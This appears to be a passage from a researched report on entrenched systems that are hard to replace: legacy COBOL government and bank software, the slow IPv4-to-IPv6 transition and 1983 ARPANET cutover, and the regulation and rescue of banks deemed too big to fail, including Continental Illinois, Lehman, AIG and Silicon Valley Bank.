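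In 2024 the IRS was testing a new processing engine that it hoped to use for the 2025 tax season. It decided to wait until the season was over "out of an abundance of caution", the commissioner told Nextgov/FCW (*IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024). The inspector general estimated that waiting would cost up to $70 million (Government Executive, *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024). That was probably a reasonable price for avoiding the risk of a mid-season failure like TSB's, which would have cost far more because the IRS deals with about 163 million taxpayers.

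The IRS has run the new engine in production since mid-2025. It has also converted from assembly to Java, a modern language, several of the steps that process a transaction before it reaches a taxpayer's account. It has not begun converting the steps that finalise accounts. The agency admits that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and that most of those who know them could retire.

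GAO's reviews show that such delays are common. *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (GAO, 2019) identified the ten federal systems most in need of replacement. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three.

| Agency | Age of system in 2019 (years) | Progress by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 8–11 | under way, no completion date |
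| Defense | 14 | finished in fiscal year 2020 |
| Small Business Administration | 17 | finished in April 2023 |
| Interior | 18 | expected August 2027 |
| Personnel Management | 34 | finished in September 2024 |
| Transportation | 35 | expected 2026 |
| Social Security Administration | 45 | expected in two or more years |
| Education | 46 | expected September 2025 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 | expected by the end of fiscal year 2035 |
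| Treasury | 51 | expected 2028 |

Agencies had replaced none of the four systems that were at least 45 years old in 2019. GAO withholds the systems' names, but National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* suggests that the Treasury's system may be the Individual Master File. Of the wider group of 65 systems that agencies had nominated in 2019, they had finished work on 28, were still working on 34 and had not started on three.

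The eleven systems chosen for the 2025 review are 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that agencies can't fix without modernising the systems. Only three had complete plans for replacement, and two had no plan at all. The Department of Defense drew up a plan for its 60-year-old contract-management system in 2015 but never carried it out because other priorities always came first.

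Systems written in other old languages can also be hard to replace. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying since 2001 to replace its health-records system, which is written in one such language. It abandoned three attempts and paused the fourth in April 2023, after installing the new software at five medical centres, because veterans and clinicians said the software didn't meet their expectations. In December 2024 the department announced that it would resume the work.

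GAO's lists, like most case histories, consist of hard cases. The auditors asked agencies for the systems most in need of replacement and gave extra points to older systems and those without a plan. The lists therefore show how long hard cases take, but not how common they are.

### What an old system costs when needs change

Keeping an old system also carries a risk, because it can do its job cheaply for decades and then fail at a new one. The pandemic put state unemployment offices in this position in March 2020. Every week for the rest of that year brought more new claims than any week between 1967 and the emergency declaration. Congress also extended benefits to gig workers and the self-employed, and added $600 a week to every payment. Policymakers would have preferred to raise benefits in proportion to each worker's old wage, but they knew the states would take too long to reprogram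 their systems. With the flat $600, the typical recipient received more in unemployment benefits than they had earned at their last job.

Wisconsin's benefit system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had patched for fifty years. It rejected over 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 a year before that, and staff had to resolve each one. The unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140. Several states were looking for COBOL programmers in the same weeks and couldn't find enough, even after some came out of retirement.

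Navarrete compared the 28 COBOL states with the other 22 to estimate what such delays cost the economy. The data came from a sample covering about 10% of US card spending, measured against January 2020. A two-way fixed-effects regression controlled for each state's usual level of spending and for daily nationwide shocks, to isolate how the gap between the two groups changed after the emergency declaration of 13 March. By this measure, spending in the COBOL states fell 2.8 percentage points further than in the others over the rest of 2020. Navarrete converts this into at least $40 billion of lost output between April and July alone.

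Without an adjustment for politics, the gap would be 4.1 points. COBOL states leaned Democratic, and their residents stayed at home more, which would have reduced spending whatever software the state used. Navarrete therefore controls for each state's Republican vote share in 2016. Further controls reduce the estimate to between 2.4 and 2.6 points.

The paper also finds that the share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere. But delays were severe everywhere, and from July to October at least a fifth of claims in both groups of states took that long.

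The spending estimate looks high. Navarrete cites other research finding that the whole $600 supplement raised total consumer spending by 2.7%. Cards account for about half of consumer spending, so a 2.8-point fall in card spending equals roughly half the effect of the whole supplement. A modest difference in delays would have to explain all of that. The official records miss some delay because they don't count the days people spent trying to file a claim, or the people who gave up. But vote share is a rough measure of caution about the virus, so some of the gap may still reflect people staying at home. COBOL in this study is also a proxy for old systems generally, with their poor websites and manual workarounds.

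Modernising would have paid for itself even if the loss was much smaller than estimated. Wisconsin signed a modernisation contract in 2021 worth up to $16.5 million. Navarrete calculates that at this price all 28 states could have modernised for under $500 million, about an eightieth of the estimated loss. Other states might well have paid more, and such contracts often overrun, but even at four times Wisconsin's price, modernising would have cost less than a tenth of the estimated loss.

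Before 2020, states had little reason to think they should replace their COBOL systems. States that used COBOL had fewer very late claims than other states before the pandemic. Some states that tried to modernise had also run into trouble with funding, or with operating the old and new systems together. An official comparing costs in 2019 would have been weighing a working system against a replacement that might fail.

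### Whether AI has shortened the work

In March 2025, Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to move the Social Security Administration's code off COBOL within months. Social Security pays benefits to around 70 million people. In its reply to GAO's review that year, the Social Security Administration said only that it continues to evaluate its old systems and to modernise them as its budget allows. This suggests that it was not about to finish a rewrite, but doesn't show what became of the plan.

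AI companies have since made similar promises. Early in 2026, Anthropic claimed that its own coding tool could cut the time needed to modernise COBOL systems from years to quarters. The IRS provides some evidence from a user of AI tools, though it is converting assembly language rather than COBOL. Its investment plan says that it used AI tools to improve the performance of the new Java code. The plan doesn't credit AI with saving time, and it still schedules years of further conversion.

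The most impressive published result comes from a different kind of software: Bun, an open-source program for running JavaScript, the main language of websites. In July 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described using AI to port 535,496 lines of it in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner has an interest in the result, but anyone can inspect the code and run it.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. At this pace, Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines would take about six months, and the million lines of the student-aid system three weeks. The Department of Education system on GAO's 2019 list is probably this student-aid system, since both date from the same year. The department was still working on it more than five years later. Officials blamed delays in the wider student-aid modernisation on too few staff with too much work. Keeping one old system running longer than planned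 cost at least $26.5 million.

AI can translate Bun quickly because it has a large set of automatic tests. Each test gives the program an input and checks the output, so developers can find out within hours whether the translated version behaves like the old one. If they miss a fault, users can go back to the previous release while someone fixes it.

A bank's core system rarely has such tests. The old code, including the three lines about free transfers, is the only complete statement of what the system should do. An AI model could translate those lines perfectly and probably explain them, but somebody at the bank must still decide whether the promise still applies. The bank then has to move millions of live accounts and check every connection to other systems. If it finds a fault a week later, it can't simply go back to the old version, because customers have made a week of payments on the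 new one.

AI has probably made reading and translating old code much cheaper. It could also write many of the missing tests by running the old code on past transactions and recording the results. But TSB's migration failed even though its data arrived safely, and the IRS postponed a switch when the new engine was already in testing. In both cases, the difficulty came after most of the code had been written. The size of the saving will remain a guess until a bank or agency publishes the time and cost of a complete AI-assisted migration.

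### Gradual replacement and sudden removal

Organisations can leave COBOL one at a time. The 22 states that had moved their unemployment systems off it by 2020 did so without the other 28, and Commonwealth Bank left without waiting for its rivals. Each exit was slow and expensive, but people with ordinary budgets and authority could order it.

Institutions that have replaced their COBOL systems could do so because the old system was still there as a fallback while they built the new one. When the IRS lost confidence in its replacement timetable in 2024, it processed another season's returns on the 1960s code. If someone discovered a flaw so dangerous that all COBOL programs had to stop at once, that fallback would be gone. Banks might have a few days before missed wages and failed payments did serious harm. Even if AI cut the time needed to build a replacement from five years to six months,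 it would arrive far too late, and every bank would be seeking the same scarce programmers at once, as the states did in 2020. The authorities would almost certainly leave the programs running and try to repair them in place.

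## The move from IPv4 to IPv6

Engineers have been trying since the 1990s to move the internet from one addressing system, IPv4, to another, IPv6. IPv6 works and about half the world's users have it, but hardly anyone can do without IPv4. A network is only useful if it can exchange data with everyone else's, so a company that runs one has less freedom to change systems than a bank that wants to leave COBOL. The bank doesn't have to wait for its rivals, because its customers don't care which language its programs use.

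### Why the internet needed new addresses

A device on the internet needs a numeric address. Data travels in small packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its destination. Internet Protocol version 4, or IPv4, has been in use since 1983, and its addresses have 32 binary digits. As Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020) explains, that limits the total to just under 4.3 billion, or about one for every two people alive. Its successor, IPv6, has 128-digit addresses, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion of them.

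By 1990, engineers already expected to run out of one important kind of IPv4 address block within a few years, Geoff Huston recalls in *Whatever happened to IPv6?* (2025). Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific. He says that in the early 1990s nobody could imagine the move to IPv6 taking more than five years.

The two systems can't communicate directly. An IPv4 packet has only 32 bits for each address, too few to hold an IPv6 address, so an IPv4 device can't address a reply to an IPv6 device. Engineers looked for a new protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged, but according to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), these designs did not prove viable. Traffic between the two systems therefore has to pass through an intermediary, such as a translator with both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address.

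### Why it pays to wait

A network that adopts IPv6 early must also keep running IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack, to reach everyone who hasn't switched. Suppose IPv4 costs a company 10 a year to run, both protocols together cost 14, and IPv6 alone would cost 8. If the company moves now, it pays an extra 4 a year until every network it needs to reach has moved, then saves 2 a year. If it waits until the others have moved, it gets the same saving without paying the extra 4. The company therefore does better by waiting even if it is certain that everyone else will move, whereas the two firms in the economic model held back because each doubted that the other would follow.

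The shortage of IPv4 addresses was expected to make companies stop waiting and move to IPv6. In the example, the company should move once IPv6 would save it more than 4 a year on IPv4 addresses. Two developments have kept the cost of those addresses down.

Network address translation lets several devices share one public IPv4 address. A home router usually has one public address and gives each phone or laptop in the house a private one. When a laptop requests a web page, the router puts its own address on the packet, records which device sent it, and passes the reply back to that device. Internet providers do the same on a larger scale, putting many households behind one address.

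Networks can also stay on IPv4 by buying addresses from organisations that have more than they need. Tom's Hardware reports that growing use of IPv6 has eased the pressure on this market. If so, the networks that move to IPv6 make it cheaper for the others to stay on IPv4.

According to RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, the industry generally expected companies to move to IPv6 well before IPv4 addresses ran out, but only one or two did. The rest now have to run both IPv4 and IPv6 while IPv4 addresses are short, so they must buy extra equipment to share addresses on the system they are meant to be leaving.

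Newer companies have less reason to wait. APNIC points out that established providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on it, whereas a newcomer can often lower its costs by building mainly on IPv6. APNIC's main example is Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator. India had passed 77% IPv6 adoption by October 2025, according to HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*.

### Thirty years of adoption

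Engineers published the first IPv6 specification in 1995, and APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) dates the first complete one to December 1998. The central pool of IPv4 addresses, which supplied the regional registries, ran out in 2011, followed by North America's own supply in 2015. World IPv6 Launch, a coordinated effort to turn the new protocol on, took place in June 2012, but U.S. federal agencies were still behind in 2018 (CircleID, *Study Finds IPv6 Adoption Still Lagging in U.S. Federal Agencies*). A Google graph that CircleID reproduces shows adoption reaching around 40% by 2024, and Google's figure first touched 50% on 28 March 2026.

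APNIC's own figure in April 2026 was lower than Google's, at 42%. Google counts the share of its users who reach it over IPv6. APNIC runs small tests inside online advertisements to measure the share of users in each country who can use IPv6, then weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. The two generally agree about individual countries, so the gap probably comes from the weighting. Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's article, argued that the true figure is probably above 65% because Google can't measure China. But APNIC's total includes China at its full weight and is still lower than Google's.

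Another commenter noticed that both graphs have risen in nearly a straight line since 2018, by about 10 percentage points every three years. At that rate, APNIC's figure would take another 17 years to reach 100%, close to the 2045 date that Huston projected in 2025. The average also covers large differences between regions. SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well* gives 52% for North America and 4% for Africa.

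Other measures of IPv6 use are much lower. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, dismissed Google's milestone as "us humans looking at youtube". He noted that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at the Seattle exchange, where networks hand data to one another. That figure probably understates use. As Palet explains, large content companies keep copies of popular videos close to viewers, so a video may cross an exchange once and then go to thousands of people.

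### Switching IPv4 off

These figures don't measure how many networks have stopped using IPv4. APNIC's *How we measure* (2025) describes its result as a measure of support for both protocols, and nobody appears to publish the share of networks that could switch IPv4 off today. That share must be far below half, because a network needs IPv4, or a translator, as long as even one important partner lacks IPv6. If a company exchanges data with 20 partners and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting IPv6, the chance that all 20 do is about 1%. With a 99% chance each, it is about 82%.

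The adoption figures give a minimum for dependence on IPv4. If IPv4 stopped working tonight, at least half the world's users would lose most of the internet. The others would lose every service without an IPv6 address, including some code-hosting sites and national broadcasters. Some affected networks already own equipment that can run IPv6, so an emergency would speed up the move, but nobody has tested by how much. No one could order the withdrawal of IPv4 either, since the global internet is not, as APNIC observes, a "command economy".

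The US government used its authority over its own agencies to require the move to IPv6. In *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020), Russell Vought, then director of the White House budget office, ordered agencies to run 20% of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal year 2023, 50% by the end of fiscal 2024 and 80% by the end of fiscal 2025. Equipment counted only if it was not using its IPv4 functions, but agencies could keep IPv4 for longer where their services connect to the public.

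Agencies almost certainly missed the final target by a wide margin. DeMar and Buraglio reported in October 2022 that the Department of Energy led the government with about 1.2% of its equipment on IPv6 alone, and that the next department had less than 0.01%. The government doesn't appear to have published a final total. A former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, writing in HSToday, could find no agency that had announced reaching 80% by October 2025, and reasoned that a successful one would have said so. The lack of announcements is weak evidence on its own, but agencies had missed earlier deadlines too. Days before one in 2012, only 11% of 1,498 government domains worked over IPv6, according to Nextgov's *Many agencies to miss IPv6 deadline* (2012).

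TIGTA's audit *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements* (2024) reports that the IRS had only 28 of its more than 200,000 devices on IPv6 alone at the end of fiscal 2023, when the target required over 40,000. Staff had taken 18 of them offline because of communication problems, and the other 10 were in development or testing. The IRS had instead given priority to making 85% of its equipment able to use both protocols.

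The IRS refused to promise that its public-facing servers would drop IPv4, because doing so could cut off taxpayers who don't have IPv6. It has a good case there, since Vought's order allowed for this problem. The excuse is less convincing for internal equipment that the public never uses. An IRS official told the auditors that the agency couldn't change over until every device on its network and every outside connection could use IPv6, a standard that would make it wait for its slowest partner.

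Some organisations have gone further and stopped using IPv4 on parts of their networks. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, has run two floors of its offices on IPv6 alone for nearly six years, according to ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026). It has also built an IPv6-only data centre and an IPv6-only network for managing its equipment. Many mobile phones have run on IPv6 alone for nearly a decade without their owners noticing. Physicists who share data from the Large Hadron Collider are removing IPv4 from their networks, and IPv6 carries 80% to 90% of their traffic on ESnet.

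This evidence shows that people can work without IPv4 on their own equipment, but not that they can do without it altogether, because the office computers still reach IPv4 websites through a translator. *Towards an IPv6-only WLCG* describes a similar arrangement for physics computing sites that need outside services.

ESnet's Nick Buraglio also warns that running both protocols hides faults. When an IPv6 connection fails, the device falls back to IPv4 and nobody investigates. His team found gaps in software, equipment and documentation only after removing IPv4 from the offices. The IRS may have had a similar problem with its 18 devices. An automatic fallback protects users, but it can leave engineers unsure whether the replacement works by itself.

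### The ARPANET's switch in 1983

The ARPANET, the internet's ancestor and a research network funded by the US Department of Defense, did change protocols on a fixed date. Huston (2022) notes in *IPv6* that its original protocol, NCP, had room for only 256 addresses. TCP/IP, the protocol family that includes IPv4, replaced NCP.

In November 1981, Jon Postel told every organisation on the network to begin work on the new software by January 1982 and to finish by 1 January 1983, when the old protocol, NCP, would end (*NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel 1981). Until then, relay computers that ran both protocols would pass mail and files between old and new machines. Postel roughly projected that the network would grow from 200 to 250 host computers over the year, and he planned for the last of them to be converted by November 1982.

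David Smallberg tested the hosts almost every week to see which could accept TCP connections. *Summary of Smallberg surveys* collects the results, including these for Telnet, a service for logging in to a remote computer.

| Date | Hosts surveyed | Accepted Telnet over TCP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 1982 | 314 | 103 | 33% |
| 28 December 1982 | 314 | 95 | 30% |
| 4 January 1983 | 315 | 151 | 48% |
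| 25 January 1983 | 323 | 182 | 56% |
| 22 February 1983 | 325 | 190 | 58% |

Four days before the deadline, fewer than a third of hosts passed the test. *Summary of Smallberg surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) estimates that at most 89% could be expected to pass, because some special-purpose machines didn't offer these services. About a third of the hosts that could be expected to pass still failed in late February. Some were down, and *Who talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1983) lists 63 of the 325 hosts as dead that day.

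The operators went ahead anyway. In *Memories of Flag Day?*, a thread on the Internet-history mailing list, the engineer Andy Malis recalls adding a setting that let the network's switching computers discard NCP packets from any chosen host. On 1 January he turned NCP off for every host without an exemption. In *Question*, an earlier thread on the same list, he describes spending that day taking calls from unhappy site managers and telling them how to ask the Defense Department's research agency for more time. The list of exemptions grew for a few days and then shrank quickly. By the end of the year, he says, very few hosts still had only NCP.

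The work of switching to TCP/IP varied greatly from site to site. In *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, Braden remembers the switch as almost a non-event for the central computer at UCLA, which had run his early version of TCP/IP for years. At another California institute, the operations manager worked around the clock for several days to fix faults in the new software.

### Size or authority

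A network of about 300 hosts is easier to change than one with billions of devices. One engineer could switch hosts off individually, and officials could judge each request for an exemption. But most hosts still didn't convert in time on their own, even though TCP/IP let users reach radio and satellite networks that NCP couldn't handle well. The number that passed the Telnet test was slightly lower on 28 December than two weeks earlier, then rose by 56 in the week of the cutoff. Malis believes that NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement, and the surveys support him.

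The federal target shows that authority alone doesn't guarantee success either. The White House budget office could give agencies orders, but it had no switch like Malis's and no control over the taxpayers and companies with which agencies exchange data. HSToday's former co-chair says agencies also faced no meaningful consequences for missing deadlines. The government has done better with its suppliers because enforcement is simple. Agencies reject bids from vendors who can't demonstrate IPv6, according to a member of ARIN's advisory council.

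The best explanation for the success of ARPANET's 1983 switch to TCP/IP is that one authority could enforce it on everyone who had to communicate. The network's small size helped mainly by making such an authority possible and exemptions manageable. ESnet's management network fits this explanation because ESnet controls the equipment at both ends. Regulators later ended LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark used throughout global finance, on a fixed date, so a small user base isn't always necessary.

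The consequences of an interruption were probably important too. If a research computer lost its connection for a few days in 1983, its users were annoyed and its managers lost some sleep. The authorities could risk cutting off two-thirds of their hosts because they expected the unprepared ones to recover quickly, and they could restore NCP to any host in serious trouble. Cutting off half of today's internet users would also disconnect hospitals and payment systems.

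### Whether finishing still matters

Huston now thinks the transition may matter less than its designers assumed. In 2022 he wrote that its end was getting close, but he revises that conclusion in *The IPv6 Transition* (Huston, 2024). He starts from the fact that IPv6 gave users nothing new, since it was "just IP, with larger addresses" (quoted in Slashdot's *IPv6 May Already Be Irrelevant*). People would pay to adopt it only if the lack of addresses held them back, and address sharing mostly prevented that.

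Content delivery networks now keep copies of web pages and videos on servers near the user. Someone who wants a video asks for it by name, and the service finds a nearby copy. Users don't know or care whether it reaches them over IPv4 or IPv6. heise's *APNIC chief scientist* summarises Huston's conclusion that people will come to think of the internet as a network of services, in which the shared address system matters much less.

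People who want to finish the move reply that IPv4 only seems to work well because operators hide the difficulties. APNIC argues that modern IPv4 networks already depend on complicated layers of address sharing, and that staying with IPv4 is no simpler or cheaper. ESnet reports lower running costs and simpler security rules in its IPv6-only data centre. HSToday's former co-chair claims that running both protocols doubles the opportunities for attack. Running both does give defenders more to secure, but the number of protocols doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

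Inder Monga, ESnet's executive director, adds that the world may soon have 900 billion AI agents and that only IPv6 could give each of them an address. This argument is weaker than ESnet's own experience, because AI agents are programs, and thousands of them can run in one data centre and share a few addresses, as a household's devices do behind a router.

Huston is probably right that most users will notice little difference whether the transition finishes in 2035 or 2045, though his critics are right that network operators will pay for two systems in the meantime. But Huston's view depends on IPv4 continuing to work tolerably well. If engineers discovered a flaw in it that they couldn't repair, the choice of protocol would matter a great deal to the half of users who have only IPv4.

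## Banks judged too big to fail

Regulators can close a bank, and often do, whereas nobody can order the internet off IPv4. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, more than 1,600 US banks closed or received government assistance between 1980 and 1994. Officials hesitate when a bank is large or has close ties to others, and they sometimes protect creditors they would rather let take losses. They usually have to decide over a weekend, while the markets are closed.

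### Why closing a bank is hard

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. It can't call in the loans overnight, so even a healthy bank can fail if too many depositors withdraw at once. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others do.

Suppose a company keeps $10 million in a US bank that closes on a Friday. Deposit insurance covers $250,000 of it. The company may eventually get back 90% of the rest, once the authorities have sold the bank's loans, but it owes its staff $1 million in wages next week and the insured money won't cover them. Waiting for the money can therefore do the company as much harm as losing part of it.

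A bank's failure can harm other banks that lent to it or send their payments through it. When its customers lose money, depositors elsewhere can also leave banks that look similar. Businesses can tolerate an interruption in payments for perhaps a few days, but selling a bank in the ordinary way takes longer. A government that guarantees the deposits is paying to avoid the harm from such an interruption.

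Rescuing a bank also creates a later problem, which economists call moral hazard. Creditors who expect the government to save a bank have less reason to care what it does with their money, so the bank can borrow cheaply and take bigger risks. Unlike a COBOL program, a bank may therefore behave more recklessly because it can't be replaced.

### Continental Illinois, Lehman and AIG

Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when its depositors began a run in May 1984. It had bought many oil and gas loans from an Oklahoma bank that lent carelessly and failed in 1982. Illinois law barred it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and borrowed from the money markets instead. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of its liabilities. It lost about 30% of its funding in ten days.

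On 17 May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, guaranteed all of the bank's creditors. It later took over 80% of the bank's parent company. The shareholders lost their investment and the managers lost their jobs, so the R Street Institute calls the episode a bailout of the creditors. The FDIC put its loss at about $1.1 billion, or 3% of the bank's assets.

Regulators acted because at least 180 other banks had substantial exposures to Continental, and because they feared that two large banks might come under pressure next. It is less clear that they were right. According to Federal Reserve History, studies of other banks' share prices found mixed but generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. Other research identified a few large institutions with very large exposures.

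Todd Conover, who regulated national banks as comptroller of the currency, defended the rescue in Congress. He admitted that "we don't have a way right now" to manage the failure of the largest banks, and the Wall Street Journal reported him as saying that the government would not currently let any of the top eleven fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". People have since applied the phrase to other businesses, including AI companies. Conover's eleven banks were a rough first threshold, and the list would have been shorter if regulators had known how to close a large bank safely.

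In September 2008, US officials made opposite decisions about two failing financial firms within two days. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy early on Monday the 15th, after officials failed to find a buyer over the weekend and refused to put public money into a sale. On Tuesday evening the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover many banks' losses on mortgage securities.

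These decisions don't show that AIG was above some threshold for rescue and Lehman below it. Officials said afterwards that Lehman lacked the collateral the Federal Reserve needed to lend to it legally, whereas AIG could pledge its valuable insurance businesses. Critics dispute the claim about Lehman. The order of events probably mattered too. By Tuesday evening, a large money-market fund had lost money on Lehman's debt, and investors were pulling out of funds they had thought were as safe as a bank account. The officials dealing with AIG could already see some of the damage from a disorderly failure, which they could only guess at on Sunday.

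### The Basel score

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to know in advance which banks would be dangerous if they failed. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, devised a score that measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method, which compares each bank with a sample that includes the world's 75 largest. A bank that accounts for 1% of the sample's total on a measure scores 100 basis points on it. The measures fall into five categories, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores. The table shows the calculation for an invented bank.

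| Category | The bank's share of the sample's total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5% of total exposures | 150 |
| Cross-border activity | 0.8% of cross-border claims, 1.0% of cross-border liabilities | 90 |
| Interconnectedness | 1.2% of claims on other financial firms, 1.5% of debts to them, 1.8% of securities outstanding | 150 |
| Substitutability | 2.7% of assets held in custody for clients, 3.3% of payments, 0.6% of underwriting, 0.6% of trading volume | 220 |
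| Complexity | 0.3% of privately traded derivatives, 0.6% of hard-to-value assets, 0.9% of securities held for trading or sale | 60 |

Most category scores are simple averages, but in substitutability, custody and payments count for a third each, and underwriting and trading for a sixth each. The five scores add up to 670 and average 134. This is above the cutoff of 130, so the bank is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. If it reduced its share of payments from 3.3% to 2.4%, its score would fall to 128 and it would leave the list, unless supervisors used their judgement to keep it there.

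G-SIBs must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, publishes the list of G-SIBs each November. The 2026 list has 29 banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The counts below come from the full list in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

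| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | none |

The cutoff corresponds to an average share of 1.3% of the sampled banks' activity, and even JPMorgan's band corresponds to only about 4% to 5%. Both shares are very low compared with dependence on IPv4, which nearly every network still needs. They make sense if officials believe customers can't wait more than a few days for a replacement. They also understate dependence within a single country, where one bank may hold a large share of deposits.

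The method is rather lenient toward the banks that are hardest to replace. The Committee found that the substitutability category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody more than intended, so it capped the category at 500. A bank that handled every payment in the sample but did little else would get 500 there and almost nothing in the other categories, so its overall score would be about 100, below the cutoff. Supervisors could still add it to the list, but the Committee expects them to overrule the score only rarely.

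The score also measures relative size, so if every bank doubled in size while the world economy stood still, no score would change. It doesn't measure how long replacing a bank would take, and the Committee tells supervisors to disregard how well a country could manage the bank's failure. The threshold of 130 therefore determines which banks must hold extra capital, but it doesn't identify the point at which a government would refuse to let a bank fail.

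### The US asset thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

The United States also used a simpler test, based on total assets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. An asset threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't account for who a bank's depositors are or how quickly they might withdraw their money.

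Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and kept far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day and were due to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. SVB's British subsidiary lost about 30% of its deposits in five to six hours. Continental had taken ten days to lose the same share of its funding.

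At first the authorities let SVB fail in the usual way. A California regulator closed it on Friday 10 March. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new bank and told uninsured depositors to expect part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose whatever costs its insurance fund least. The systemic risk exception, for failures that threaten the wider economy, needs the approval of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president.

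On Sunday, officials used the exception to guarantee all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank with $110 billion in assets that was also suffering a run. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). By law, the FDIC recovers such losses from other banks.

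Officials ordered an ordinary failure for SVB and abandoned that plan within two days. Few cases show the limit of what they will tolerate as clearly. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concludes that they changed course mainly because other banks had similar businesses and funding, so uninsured depositors might have fled those too. SVB's size was not the main reason, and Kathleen Day, who has written a book about US financial crises, told Marketplace (2023) that "too big to fail" should be "too essential to fail".

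First Republic Bank was slightly larger, at about $230 billion, but needed no exception when it failed on 1 May. JPMorgan Chase took over all its deposits and reopened its branches that morning as JPMorgan branches. The failure cost the FDIC an estimated $13 billion. In Britain, the Bank of England planned to put SVB's subsidiary, which had £11.6 billion in assets, into insolvency because the subsidiary performed no critical function. By Monday the Bank had instead sold it to HSBC for £1, and customers kept access to their accounts. In these cases a willing buyer mattered more than size. SVB failed too fast for the FDIC to look for a buyer beforehand.

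The official reviews disagree about how much the 2018 change contributed to SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" and admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. It also found that the change had lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. Stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, it said, but would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The Federal Reserve's inspector general put more of the blame on supervisory staff. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general blamed the lighter rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

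Rapid growth made size thresholds less useful. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets had to give the FDIC a plan for their own failure. SVB passed that size in 2021 and filed its first plan in December 2022. The FDIC was still reviewing the plan when SVB collapsed three months later. Signature's plan was due in June 2023, three months after the bank failed.

### How a large bank is supposed to fail

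Regulators have tried to separate a bank's essential services from the company that provides them, so that the company can fail while the services continue. This process, called resolution, can mean selling the bank, moving its accounts to a temporary "bridge bank" owned by the authorities, or keeping it open and making its investors bear the losses.

The last method depends on debt that the authorities can turn into shares, a step known as bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $80 billion of deposits, $15 billion of this debt and $5 billion from shareholders. It then loses $8 billion. The shareholders lose all $5 billion, and the authorities cancel $3 billion of the debt to cover the rest. They convert the remaining $12 billion into new shares. The bank now has $92 billion in assets, $80 billion in deposits and $12 billion in capital, which is more than twice its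 capital before the loss. Depositors have lost nothing, and the government hasn't paid for the loss.

If the bank had raised that $15 billion from deposits instead, it would owe depositors $95 billion and have $92 billion to pay them with. SVB, Signature and First Republic lacked this kind of debt, and the Financial Stability Board believes all three would have benefited from it.

Fresh capital alone doesn't stop a run. If depositors in the example tried to withdraw $40 billion on Monday morning, the bank couldn't sell its loans quickly enough to pay them. Authorities therefore also need a central bank or government that will lend to the bank on a very large scale until customers trust it again.

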